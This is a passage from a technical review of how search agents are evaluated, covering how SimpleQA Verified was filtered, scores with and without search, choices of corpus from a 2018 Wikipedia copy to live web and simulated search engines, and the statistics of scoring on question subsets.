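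| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts removed repetition, since many questions shared a source page or were near copies of each other. The original set has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, such as Turbo in Antioquia (1840) and Motavita in Boyacá (1816). It also has eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about which *South Park* episode something happens in. Haas and colleagues attribute the repetition to the trainers' incentives. Trainers had to find questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so they could reuse one kind of fact that worked. For a search agent, all 119 municipality questions test nearly the same lookup.

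Haas and colleagues next removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their sources were on websites that use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to use their content. As a result, the remaining questions probably have sources that an agent can open more easily. Balancing then reduced the number of dates, which make up 22% of answers in Epoch AI's breakdown of the finished set.

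To find conflicting sources, Haas and colleagues compared the original reference pages with the answers of several models that could search. They corrected some reference answers and removed 145 of the 1,218 questions still in the set, or 12%. That is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. Haas and colleagues were stricter, dropping numeric questions whenever the sources differed from the stored answer by more than 5%. But their earlier filtering may also have raised the share of faulty questions. When choosing among similar questions or thinning out a topic, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Models usually fail a question whose reference answer is wrong, so this preference tends to keep faulty questions.

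The same check makes SimpleQA Verified easier for search agents. If models with search could not get within 5% of a numeric reference answer, the question was likely to be removed. The remaining questions are therefore, to some extent, ones on which models with search already agreed with the reference answer.

The final cut removed 73 questions that all the leading models got right, to leave room for improvement. Correcting the answers and accepting a range of numbers had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, and this cut lowered it to 55.6. Most models score about the same on SimpleQA Verified as on the original. The main exceptions are GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about four points lower on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the other two, were used to help select the questions, which may explain the lower scores.

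### Scores without search

Models answer many more SimpleQA questions from memory than they did in 2024, when the best result Wei and colleagues reported was 42.7%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares six models. It classes SimpleQA Verified as a knowledge test and describes search tools only for other benchmarks, so its scores on that test should be from models working without search. The table shows these scores beside the same models' scores on the harder BrowseComp questions, where they could search.

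| Model | SimpleQA Verified, no search | BrowseComp, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1 | 79.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 | 83.2 |

Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score on SimpleQA Verified without search, but it did about as well on BrowseComp as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 21 points higher on SimpleQA Verified. The companies may have used different harnesses for BrowseComp, so the small gaps there mean little. But if SimpleQA Verified without search measured something close to searching ability, one would expect the 39-point range in the middle column to be reflected more clearly in the last column.

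Model size strongly affects recall. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash scored 34.1%, against 57.9% for V4-Pro, and DeepSeek attributes the gap to larger models retaining more knowledge from training. Reasoning also helps, since V4-Pro scored only 45.0% when it answered without thinking first. Some low scores may also reflect caution. When Epoch AI asked the questions without encouraging guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

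Researchers can reproduce scores fairly well when models answer without search. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of both tests, repeats one of the runs by Haas and colleagues. GPT-5 nano got 10.8% right in the repeat and 10.2% in the original. Scores with search are harder to reproduce because the search engine and the web change.

### Scores with search

Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and concluded that researchers should use it only to measure what models remember. They gave no figure, but DeepSeek published scores for the original SimpleQA. Its 2025 page for V3.2-Exp listed the benchmark under "Agentic Tool Use", with 97.1% for that model and 96.8% for its predecessor, which is about what an agent that always found the truth would score. The same two models scored 40.1% and 38.5% on BrowseComp.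 By the time of *DeepSeek-V4*, the company was using BrowseComp to test search and had moved SimpleQA, in its Verified version, to the knowledge tests.

Search also removes most of the difference between strong and weak models. Without search, Wei and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 38.2% on SimpleQA and GPT-4o mini at 8.6%. In March 2025 OpenAI released a web search tool that ran on versions of the same two models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents* reported SimpleQA scores of 90% and 88%. The gap shrank from about 30 points to two because the small model, which knew few of the answers, could read them from a web page nearly as well as the large one.

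Even so, researchers have kept using both sets to rank search systems. In *Open Deep Search*, Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues (2025) note that SimpleQA was meant for models without web browsing, then use it to compare systems that can browse. They also use FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| System, with web access | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
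| GPT-4o Search Preview | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| Open Deep Search, version 2 | 88.3 | 75.3 |
| Open Deep Search, version 1 | 87.7 | 56.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 85.8 | 44.4 |
| Perplexity | 82.4 | 42.4 |

The five systems score within 8 points of one another on SimpleQA but are spread over 33 points on FRAMES. The two versions of Open Deep Search show this difference best. Both use DeepSeek-R1, but version 1 writes its actions as text and version 2 writes them as code. Version 2 scores 18.6 points higher on FRAMES but only 0.6 points higher on SimpleQA, so the change would look unimportant to someone who had only the SimpleQA scores.

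In *EigentSearch-Q+*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an addition to a web-browsing agent that makes it explicitly plan its queries and check its evidence. They ran it with four models. The addition raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and by 4 to 12 points on a set of 100 harder search questions, though results on so small a set are noisy. Their headline result is an average across four benchmarks, weighted by size. SimpleQA Verified had the least room for improvement but the most influence on that average, at 38%, while the 100 harder questions counted for 4%.

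Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) dropped SimpleQA as a test of search, describing it in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* as "saturated by models equipped with basic browsing capabilities". They built a set of invented future scenarios instead.

### A floor test and a price list

SimpleQA is still a useful test of whether an agent's basic parts work. To answer a question correctly without remembering the answer, an agent must write a sensible query, open or read a result, pick out the right line, and report it in a form the grader accepts. Plain search tools reached about 90% in early 2025, so a new agent that scores 70% probably has a fault in one of those parts. An agent that scores 95% passes the test, but its developer still knows very little about how it would handle a question that takes several searches.

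This check of the search tool works best with a model that remembers few of the answers. If the tool failed completely, the drop in GPT-4o mini's score would be obvious, from 88% to around 9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro might still answer about three-quarters of SimpleQA Verified correctly from memory.

Once most agents score about the same, the cost of each correct answer is also worth comparing. Neowin's *OpenAI releases new tools to help developers build AI agents* gave the 2025 price of OpenAI's search tool as $30 per thousand queries with GPT-4o and $25 with GPT-4o mini. With one query per question, running all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would cost about $130 with GPT-4o or $108 with GPT-4o mini. Each correct answer would cost about 3.3 cents or 2.8 cents, respectively. These figures exclude charges for the text the models read and write.

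More elaborate agents often look poor by this measure. The addition that Zhang and colleagues tested used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies bill for) on average across their four benchmarks. That may be worthwhile for a gain of 12 points on hard questions, but on SimpleQA Verified the gain was at most 2.3 points. With Minimax M2.5, one of their four models, an agent that could only call Google's search did at least as well on SimpleQA Verified as one that could also open and navigate web pages.

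## Fixed collections, the live web and simulated search engines

A search agent can be tested on SimpleQA's questions as they are, but each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs that must be removed first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, trained search agents with reinforcement learning and tested them on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions. They kept only each question and its reference answer, so the agent had to find the evidence with its search tool.

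In the original MuSiQue task, the evidence is always among the 20 paragraphs given to the model, but a search may never return it. Trivedi and colleagues checked that a model could answer each step from that step's paragraph. They had no reason to check whether another copy of Wikipedia, or today's web, gives the same answer.

MuSiQue doesn't specify what a search agent should search, so each research group decides. Many use a fixed collection of documents, and others search the live web. In simulated search, a language model or saved results replace the search engine.

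### A 2018 copy of Wikipedia

Chen and colleagues search a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and Jin and colleagues also use a 2018 copy. It comes as about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding retriever, a fairly small neural network, turns every passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Its training gives a question and a passage that answers it similar vectors. When a query arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and scores each passage by

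$$s(q,d) = E(q)\cdot E(d)$$

where $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ are the vectors of the query and the passage. The product is larger when the vectors are more alike, and the agent receives the passages with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues return five per query, and Jin and colleagues return three.

The agent gets a few hundred words per search and cannot open the rest of an article. If a passage about Billy Giles ends before his death, the agent has to write another query, which may not return the next passage. Vectors also tend to capture the general meaning of a text better than exact names, so a query about an obscure person can return passages about similar people. The age of the copy matters more for SimpleQA, because its questions could use facts up to the end of 2023, and a 2018 encyclopedia doesn't include an award given in 2021.

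Searching a fixed collection costs almost nothing, and the same query always returns the same passages. Jin and colleagues could therefore give every method they compared the same retriever and number of passages.

Scores from different papers are harder to compare, even when the corpus is nearly the same. Chen and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter agent reached 22.3% exact match on MuSiQue, against 19.6% for Jin and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues trained on MuSiQue's training questions, while Jin and colleagues used HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The extra passages may have helped too, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't show which training method is better.

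### MuSiQue's own paragraphs as the corpus

Some researchers have their agents search a much smaller collection made from the benchmark itself. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes down what it expects to know after each step and checks each search result against that expectation. For MuSiQue, it searched about 84,000 paragraphs collected from the dataset's training and development questions.

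This pool is clearly easier to search than all of Wikipedia. It is about 250 times smaller than the 2018 copy, and it is certain to contain the evidence for every development question, in the wording used to build MuSiQue. It also contains far fewer other people called Giles to confuse a search for "Giles". Searching it is still not trivial, because it includes all the distractors, and Jeong and colleagues attribute about 76% of their agent's MuSiQue failures to retrieval.

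Jeong and colleagues give two sizes for the MuSiQue corpus. In the caption of their results table, it is 5 million Wikipedia paragraphs, the same as for HotpotQA, but in their appendix it is 84,000. The appendix is probably right, because it lists the corpus size among the detailed settings. Their GPT-4o agent scored 41.4% exact match, which they compare with scores of 8.6% to 34.2% copied from other papers. Some of those systems may have searched a different corpus, and the 34.2% came from a system built on the older GPT-3.

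The harness also reads the number of hops from each question's identifier in the dataset and asks the model to split the question into that many parts. A search agent would not normally have this number, because users don't usually say how many steps a question takes, such as the three in the Billy Giles question.

### Changing only the search tool

In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the search tool matters by keeping the model and the documents fixed and changing only how the agent searches. They used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for search. They matched MuSiQue's article titles to a May 2026 release of Wikipedia, which gave them 16,583 full pages and 2,409 usable questions. They didn't check the content of the matched pages, so some may no longer contain the fact that a question needs.

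Their agents ranked pages with BM25, an embedding retriever, or a combination of the two rankings. BM25 is a long-established formula that scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The ranges in the table cover the different versions of each set-up.

| How the agent gets its evidence | MuSiQue, exact match (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One search using the question, then an answer | 7.8–11.0 | 1,000–2,000 |
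| Repeated searches, each returning full pages | 20.5–20.9 | 95,000–108,000 |
| Repeated searches, opening chosen pages in full | 21.8–26.1 | 39,000–43,000 |
| Repeated searches, opening chosen sections | 23.4–24.6 | 22,000–23,000 |
| Shell commands run directly on the files | 26.3–26.9 | 47,000–63,000 |
| Searches with required or excluded words, opening chosen sections | 27.9–29.2 | 21,000–24,000 |

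The same model's accuracy ranges from 20.5% to 29.2% across the set-ups that allow repeated searches. A reader who saw these two scores in different papers might well conclude that the higher one came from a better model.

The best way of ranking pages also depends on the search tool's other features. When the agent opened full pages, the combined ranking scored 21.8%, compared with 26.1% for BM25 alone. When the agent could require or exclude words, the combined ranking was the best of the three, at 29.2%. The retriever that scores best with one kind of agent may therefore not be the best for another.

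Differences of a point or two in the table mean little. The agents in the last row received a manual on writing queries, which the others did not need. Wang and colleagues also report introducing an early-stopping rule partway through the experiments.

Wang and colleagues also sorted their agents' failures, and they seem to disagree with Jeong and colleagues about where MuSiQue is hard. On the two Wikipedia sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the agent opened a supporting page but still failed exact match on 48% to 60% of all questions. Wang and colleagues count these as failures to extract or combine evidence, not as retrieval failures. But opening a single supporting page is enough to put a question in this group, so an agent that found where Giles died but never found the next page would count as having failed to combine the evidence. Exact match also counts some correct answers as failures because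 they are worded differently. Much of the disagreement may come from these definitions, and the rest from the different models and pools.

### Live search

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested a 7-billion-parameter agent on the live web. The agent's search tool accepts one or more queries and returns ten results per query, each with a title, web address and short snippet. The agent can then ask to read a page. Another model reads the page one segment at a time from the top, saving anything relevant and deciding whether to continue, then returns its notes. This second model stops if the first segments look irrelevant, so it can miss a fact near the bottom of a long article.

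An agent searching the live web can read whole articles and sources beyond Wikipedia, but it depends on servers that the experimenters don't control. Some websites detect automated visitors and return irrelevant content or nothing. Search providers limit customers' request rates, for example to 200 per second. Zheng and colleagues ran 4,096 attempts per training step, each with up to ten tool calls, so one step could require about 41,000 calls. They spread the work over 50 servers, retried failed requests, and saved search results for seven days to reuse for identical queries.

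Storing search results saves money and keeps them steady for a week, but it doesn't make an evaluation repeatable a year later, when the engine may rank pages differently and some pages will have changed or vanished. Researchers who want to compare a new agent with DeepResearcher on equal terms have to run both at the same time with the same tools. The live web may also contain the benchmark's answer key, which a copy of Wikipedia saved before the benchmark was published cannot.

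Live web search doesn't seem to help much on MuSiQue. Zheng and colleagues tested Search-o1, which prompts a model to search while it reasons, with both a local copy of Wikipedia and live web search. Its accuracy, as graded by a language model, was 21.3% with the local copy and 19.7% with the web. MuSiQue's facts come from Wikipedia, so the rest of the web may mostly add pages to sort through.

On Bamboogle, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 53.6%. Zheng and colleagues say this is because Bamboogle needs knowledge beyond Wikipedia. That is a partial explanation at best, since annotators wrote its questions from Wikipedia articles. Better ranking by a commercial engine, or the ability to read a full page, could explain the gain just as well.

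### A language model as the search engine

Training on the live web can take hundreds of thousands of searches, and the trainer has no control over the quality of the results. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate the search engine during training.

1. They prompted a language model to answer questions using a real search engine and saved each query with the documents that came back.
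2. A model judge labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query, and "noisy" otherwise.
3. They trained another model, usually one with 14 billion parameters, to write documents of either kind. A single word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", selects the kind.

When the agent in training writes a query, the harness sends it to the simulator. The prompt tells the simulator that it is Google and asks for five documents of about 30 words each. The agent receives these invented documents where real search results would go.

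Sun and colleagues make the results worse as training goes on. If $t$ is the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, the probability that the simulator's documents will be noisy is

$$P(t) = P_0 + (P_1 - P_0)\,\frac{4^{t} - 1}{3}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting probability and $P_1$ is the final one. The 4 is the default value of a setting, and the 3 is that value minus one. With these values, noise rises slowly at first. A quarter of the way through training, the probability has covered about 14% of the distance from $P_0$ to $P_1$. It has covered a third by the halfway point and 61% by the three-quarter point. The agent can thus learn the format and the basic idea of searching from good results before it has to cope with bad ones.

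Sun and colleagues compared the schedule with a constant noise probability of 0.5. Both of the 3-billion-parameter models they tried scored one to two points higher with the schedule, averaged over seven question sets. On MuSiQue, one model scored higher with the schedule (13.0% against 10.6%) and the other slightly lower (13.8% against 14.2%).

The simulator's prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer and the reference answer. Sun and colleagues include them because the simulator's knowledge is limited. Without them, a 14-billion-parameter model asked about Billy Giles would probably have to make up a place of death.

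This is tolerable in training, because the harness already uses the reference answer to calculate the agent's reward, and the aim is for the agent to search properly afterwards. The agent might learn to trust search results too much, but a later test on a real engine would show that.

In an evaluation, the same prompt would make the score meaningless. Because the prompt contains the final answer, the agent could search for "Billy Giles" and receive a document stating that people use the pound sterling in the city where he died, which would reduce the three steps to one. Removing the answer from the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because the simulator would then supply facts from its own memory, and the score would partly measure the simulator's knowledge.

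Sun and colleagues avoid this by testing every agent on real Google results, five per query. In one test, they train the same 3-billion-parameter model each time and change only the source of search results.

| Search results during training | MuSiQue on real Google, exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.0 |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, prompted only | 4.2 |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, trained to imitate search results | 10.0 |
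| 7-billion-parameter simulator, trained | 12.6 |
| 14-billion-parameter simulator, trained | 13.0 |
| Google | 11.2 |

The two larger trained simulators did about as well as Google. Their lead of one or two points is too small to show that invented results are better than real ones, but an agent can evidently learn to use a search engine without having access to one.

### Saved results and fixed web pages

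A harness can also replay saved results from a real search engine. This works well for repeating a run exactly, because the results for all the agent's old queries are saved. But a new agent will phrase its queries differently, and the harness can't return results for queries that were never sent before.

A mock search tool gets around this by running a small search engine over a saved set of pages, so that any query returns something. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, gave all the models they compared the same mock tool and report that its scores were consistent with those from live web search. This may not carry over to MuSiQue or SimpleQA, which were not among their six benchmarks. Three of the six are multiple-choice exams, where a model can often do well without searching, so mock and live scores would probably agree on those even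 if the mock tool were poor. They also saved only pages relevant to the tasks, so an agent using the tool has far fewer irrelevant pages to ignore than it would on the web.

BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 difficult questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages, and human-checked labels mark the pages that support each answer. Because every agent searches the same pages, experimenters can change either the agent or the retriever while keeping the other fixed. This separates their effects, which live-web scores can't do if one group pairs a strong model with a weak retriever and another does the reverse.

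Wang and colleagues used it to test six embedding models with the same agent. Accuracy ranged from 34.6% to 38.0%, and the largest embedding model was not the best. Using the labels, they also found that no supporting page ever appeared in the agent's results on 43% to 47% of the questions. This count would be hard to make on the live web, where there is no full list of the pages that would have helped.

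MuSiQue's pool has similar advantages, because the dataset marks the supporting paragraphs. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks these advantages unless someone matches those paragraphs to its 100-word passages. Both BrowseComp-Plus and the MuSiQue pool are much smaller than what a deployed agent searches. They also leave out blocked pages and slow servers, so they test retrieval and reasoning better than they predict performance on the open web.

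### One agent with two scores

Published scores can be hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues reported that DeepResearcher answered 29.3% of MuSiQue questions correctly, while Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, listed it at 62.8%. In both papers, a model marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and Wan and colleagues averaged their score over four runs.

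The scores also differ on the other question sets that both groups used. TriviaQA and PopQA, like Natural Questions, consist mostly of single-step questions.

| Question set | Zheng and colleagues (%) | Wan and colleagues (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 79.8 | −5.2 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 78.3 | +5.5 |
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 79.8 | +15.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 85.4 | +18.8 |
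| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 89.6 | +27.7 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 81.1 | +28.4 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 62.8 | +33.5 |

The questions differed. Zheng and colleagues drew 512 at random from MuSiQue's development set. Wan and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro remove question-answer pairs that it judged to be badly worded, ambiguous or wrong, which left 116 MuSiQue questions. Such a filter should raise the score, because agents tend to fail faulty questions. But to raise it from 29.3% to 62.8% on its own, the filter would have had to remove at least 53% of the questions, even if DeepResearcher had failed every one it removed.

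The filter could have removed that many questions, since the same procedure discarded 62% of those in one of Wan and colleagues' training mixtures. But it probably didn't remove only failures, judging by Bamboogle, where both groups started with the same 125 questions. Based on Zheng and colleagues' score, DeepResearcher got 91 of them right. The filter kept 83, and based on the new score, DeepResearcher got about 65 of those right. If nothing else had changed, DeepResearcher would have correctly answered 26 of the 42 discarded questions. The filter might behave differently on MuSiQue, where more questions are faulty, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

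**The judge** changed from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This could explain the whole gap only if GPT-4o-mini had rejected more than half of DeepResearcher's correct answers. That seems very unlikely, especially as the 29.3% is close to the agent's token F1 of 27.1 on the same questions. Wan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with a cheaper version on 97.6% of 1,176 answers, but didn't compare it with GPT-4o-mini. The new judge could still have added a few points.

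The tools may have differed too. In its own paper, DeepResearcher searched Google and read pages through a text-based browser. Wan and colleagues' own agent also searches Google, but it reads pages through a different service and uses a small Gemini model to extract the relevant parts. They describe the tools each rival agent used in its original study, so it is unclear which tools DeepResearcher had when they ran it themselves. The web had also changed between the original study and their run.

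Zheng and colleagues also tested Search-R1, the agent that Jin and colleagues trained, and it scored 27.5% on MuSiQue with a local copy of Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues list it at 61.0%. Its score rose by 33.5 points, the same as DeepResearcher's, so the gap between the two agents stayed at 1.8 points. The cause of these rises is therefore more likely to be something that affected both agents equally, such as the questions, the judge or a new shared tool, than anything particular to DeepResearcher. The published figures are not enough to work out how much each of these contributed.

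The relative standing of agents can also change with the set-up. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Google, the agent they trained with simulated search scored 18.0% on MuSiQue by exact match, level with Search-R1 at 18.2%. Wan and colleagues list the same agent at 11.4%, almost 50 points behind Search-R1, even though their questions were cleaner and their judge more lenient than exact match. They attribute the weakness of such agents to training without the live web, but Search-R1 also trained without it, and Sun and colleagues had already tested both agents on real Google results. An unfamiliar prompt or format for search results could have caused the drop, since small agents can depend heavily on the format they trained with.

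Two fairly cheap experiments would settle much of this. The first would have both judges grade the same saved answers. The second would run each agent on the same 116 questions, once with its original prompt and tools and once with the new ones.

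## Scoring on a subset of the questions

Wan and colleagues filtered MuSiQue down to 116 questions. More often, evaluators use part of a benchmark to save time and money.

In *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), an agent using the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to search a June 2026 copy of Wikipedia averaged 8.8 searches, about 105,000 tokens and 54 seconds per MuSiQue question. At that rate, all 2,417 development questions would need about 21,000 searches and 250 million tokens, and would take 36 hours if the agent worked on one question at a time. HotpotQA's questions are easier, but there are 7,405 of them, which would take about 60 hours.

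Searches on a local copy are free, but at the $25 to $30 per thousand queries that OpenAI charged for its search tool in 2025, the 21,000 searches for one run of one agent would cost $530 to $635. Xiong and Zhang ran two small open models on the full question sets but gave the commercial models only 300 random questions from each large set.

Chen and colleagues used the full development sets. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused sets of 500 test questions that Trivedi and colleagues had released with a 2023 paper. Zheng and colleagues, who had to search the live web, drew 512 questions at random from each development set. Bamboogle is so small that everyone in the table used all of it.

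| Evaluation | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7,405 | 12,576 | 2,417 | 125 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 512 | 512 | 512 | 125 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| Xiong and Zhang, commercial models | 300 | 300 | 300 | 125 |

A full run of SimpleQA is more affordable because most of its questions need only a search or two. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) started from all 4,326 questions. Zhang and colleagues used SimpleQA Verified, which is a selection rather than a random sample, so there is no statistical reason to expect scores on it to match scores on the original set.

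### Filters

The score on a random sample of the questions estimates the score on the full set, with some error. Filtering the questions changes what the score measures, and adding more questions doesn't correct for that.

Pham and colleagues wanted to save laptop battery by stopping agents that were likely to fail. They excluded every question that the model could answer without internet access, so the agent would have to search. For SimpleQA, this left 3,525 valid runs with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4,231 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The accuracies of 86% and 73%, respectively, therefore measure how often each agent correctly answered questions that its model couldn't answer without searching.

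This is useful to measure, but the two agents were scored on different questions, because 801 were excluded for the larger model and only 95 for the smaller one. If the agents had answered all the excluded questions correctly, they would have scored about 89% and 74% on the full set, a gap of 15 points instead of 13. A fairer comparison would score both agents on the questions whose answers neither model knows.

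*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) kept a HotpotQA question only if all its supporting articles were among the top 50 BM25 results for the question, to avoid mistaking a retrieval failure for a reasoning failure. The paper studied how much each document helps a search agent by deleting documents one at a time and rerunning the rest of the search. It did this for 23,322 documents on 1,000 questions, so covering all 7,405 questions would have taken a great deal of computation.

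The remaining questions are those whose evidence is within reach, so accuracy on them is probably higher than accuracy overall. The filter may also remove many of the questions that most need a second search, since an article that a question doesn't name can share few words with that question.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also fixed the mix of question types at about 70% bridge and 30% comparison questions, compared with 80% and 20% in the full development set. When the baseline model of Yang and colleagues had to search all of Wikipedia, it did much better on comparison questions than on bridge questions, so the change of mix alone would raise its overall F1 from 34.2 to 36.3. The different mix is not a problem in a study of documents, but it would matter to someone comparing the agent's accuracy with full-set scores.

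A subset called "random" can still have such quotas. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build their own feedback, includes a baseline called Random120. Its maintainers chose sixteen sources and set a quota for each, so the draw is random only within each source.

Leaving out unfinished runs also means scoring only some of the questions. Xiong and Zhang's 9-billion-parameter agent answered only 73% of MuSiQue questions and ran out of steps on most of the others. It scored 40.5%, but would have scored about 55% if the unfinished runs had been left out.

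Scoring only a subset of the questions can change which agent looks best. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with three different rewards. The agent rewarded only for exact matches had the lowest overall score, but it was the most accurate of the three on multi-hop runs that finished after two searches, at 38.6% against 37.8% and 34.1%. It failed to finish 22.8% of its multi-hop runs, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the others.

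### How far off a random sample can be

Suppose an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen questions correctly. The usual 95% interval for its score is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If many evaluators each drew their own random sample, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the agent's true score. The margin is widest when $p$ is 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

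| Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Margin at 20% or 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | ±8.8 | ±7.0 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 |
| 300 | ±5.7 | ±4.5 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 |
| 2,417 | ±2.0 | ±1.6 |

Xiong and Zhang report scores for the same two small models on the full sets and on the 300-question samples. On MuSiQue, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% on the full set and 33.7% on the sample, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 40.5% and 43.7%. Both changes are well within the margin of error, but together they doubled the gap between the models from 5 points to 10. On HotpotQA, the smaller model led by 70.9% to 69.2% on the full set but trailed by 71.3% to 73.0% on the sample.

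On the same 300 MuSiQue questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.7%, three questions ahead of the 9-billion-parameter model. That gap is almost no evidence about which model is better. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3%, 41 questions ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck.

The formula slightly overstates the error when the aim is only to estimate the score on a particular finite set. For 500 of MuSiQue's 2,417 questions, the margin is about a tenth narrower than in the table. If an agent runs on all 2,417, its score on that set has no sampling error, and the ±2.0 is the margin of error for estimating its score on new questions of the same kind.

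The confidence interval is probably too narrow for that purpose. The formula treats questions as independent, but Trivedi and colleagues allowed one single-step question to appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, so an agent that can't find one fact may fail several questions.

### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Each score in a comparison has its own sampling error. If two agents each answer a different random sample of 500 questions and get half right, the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points on each score and ±6.2 points on the difference between them.

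Giving both agents the same 500 questions usually makes the comparison sharper. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference, so only the disagreements matter. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first agent gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, the difference and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

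If two agents disagree on 100 of 500 questions, with each right on about half of those, the margin is ±3.9 points. Two unrelated agents that each get half the questions right would disagree on about 250, and the margin would be ±6.2 points again. The margin is smaller only when the agents tend to get the same questions right and wrong, as search agents with similar models and the same corpus usually do.

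Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 31.4% on MuSiQue, against 25.8% for Search-R1. On 500 questions, that is 157 correct answers against 129. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 5.6-point lead has a margin of error of ±5.6 points, so it is borderline. If instead there were 100 questions that only one agent got right, 64 for Zhao's agent and 36 for Search-R1, the margin would be ±3.9 points and the lead would be fairly convincing. A reader can't tell from the two percentages alone whether this was the case. On Bamboogle, Search-R1 led by 47.2% to 42.4%, a difference of only six questions.

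A very small gap is inconclusive even when both agents answer the same questions. Zheng and colleagues scored DeepResearcher at 29.3% on MuSiQue and a version of Search-R1 at 28.3%, a difference of about five correct answers on 512 questions.

A paired comparison also needs the older agent's result on each question. Researchers who copy a score from an earlier paper don't have these results, and the earlier agent often answered different questions.

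### Repeating the run

An agent can answer the same question differently on different runs, because the model picks its words partly at random and live search results change. Rerunning the agent on the same questions measures this variation, but doesn't show whether those questions are easier or harder than the full benchmark.

Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance between questions, meaning how much the agent's chance of success differs from one question to another, and $\sigma_r^2$ the average variance between runs on a single question. The variance of an average score over $R$ runs of $n$ questions is

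$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}\right)$$

Repeating the run shrinks only the second term. Suppose an agent always gets 40% of questions right, always gets 40% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Then $\sigma_q^2$ is 0.20 and $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.05. With 500 questions, four runs reduce the margin from ±4.4 to ±4.0 percentage points. One run on 2,000 questions costs the same and would reduce it to ±2.2.

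Adding unused questions is therefore usually better than adding runs. Repeats make more sense for Bamboogle, which has no more questions to add. Wan and colleagues averaged four runs, but with 116 questions the margin at DeepResearcher's 62.8% is almost ±9 percentage points. The repeats would narrow that only a little unless its answers varied a lot from run to run.

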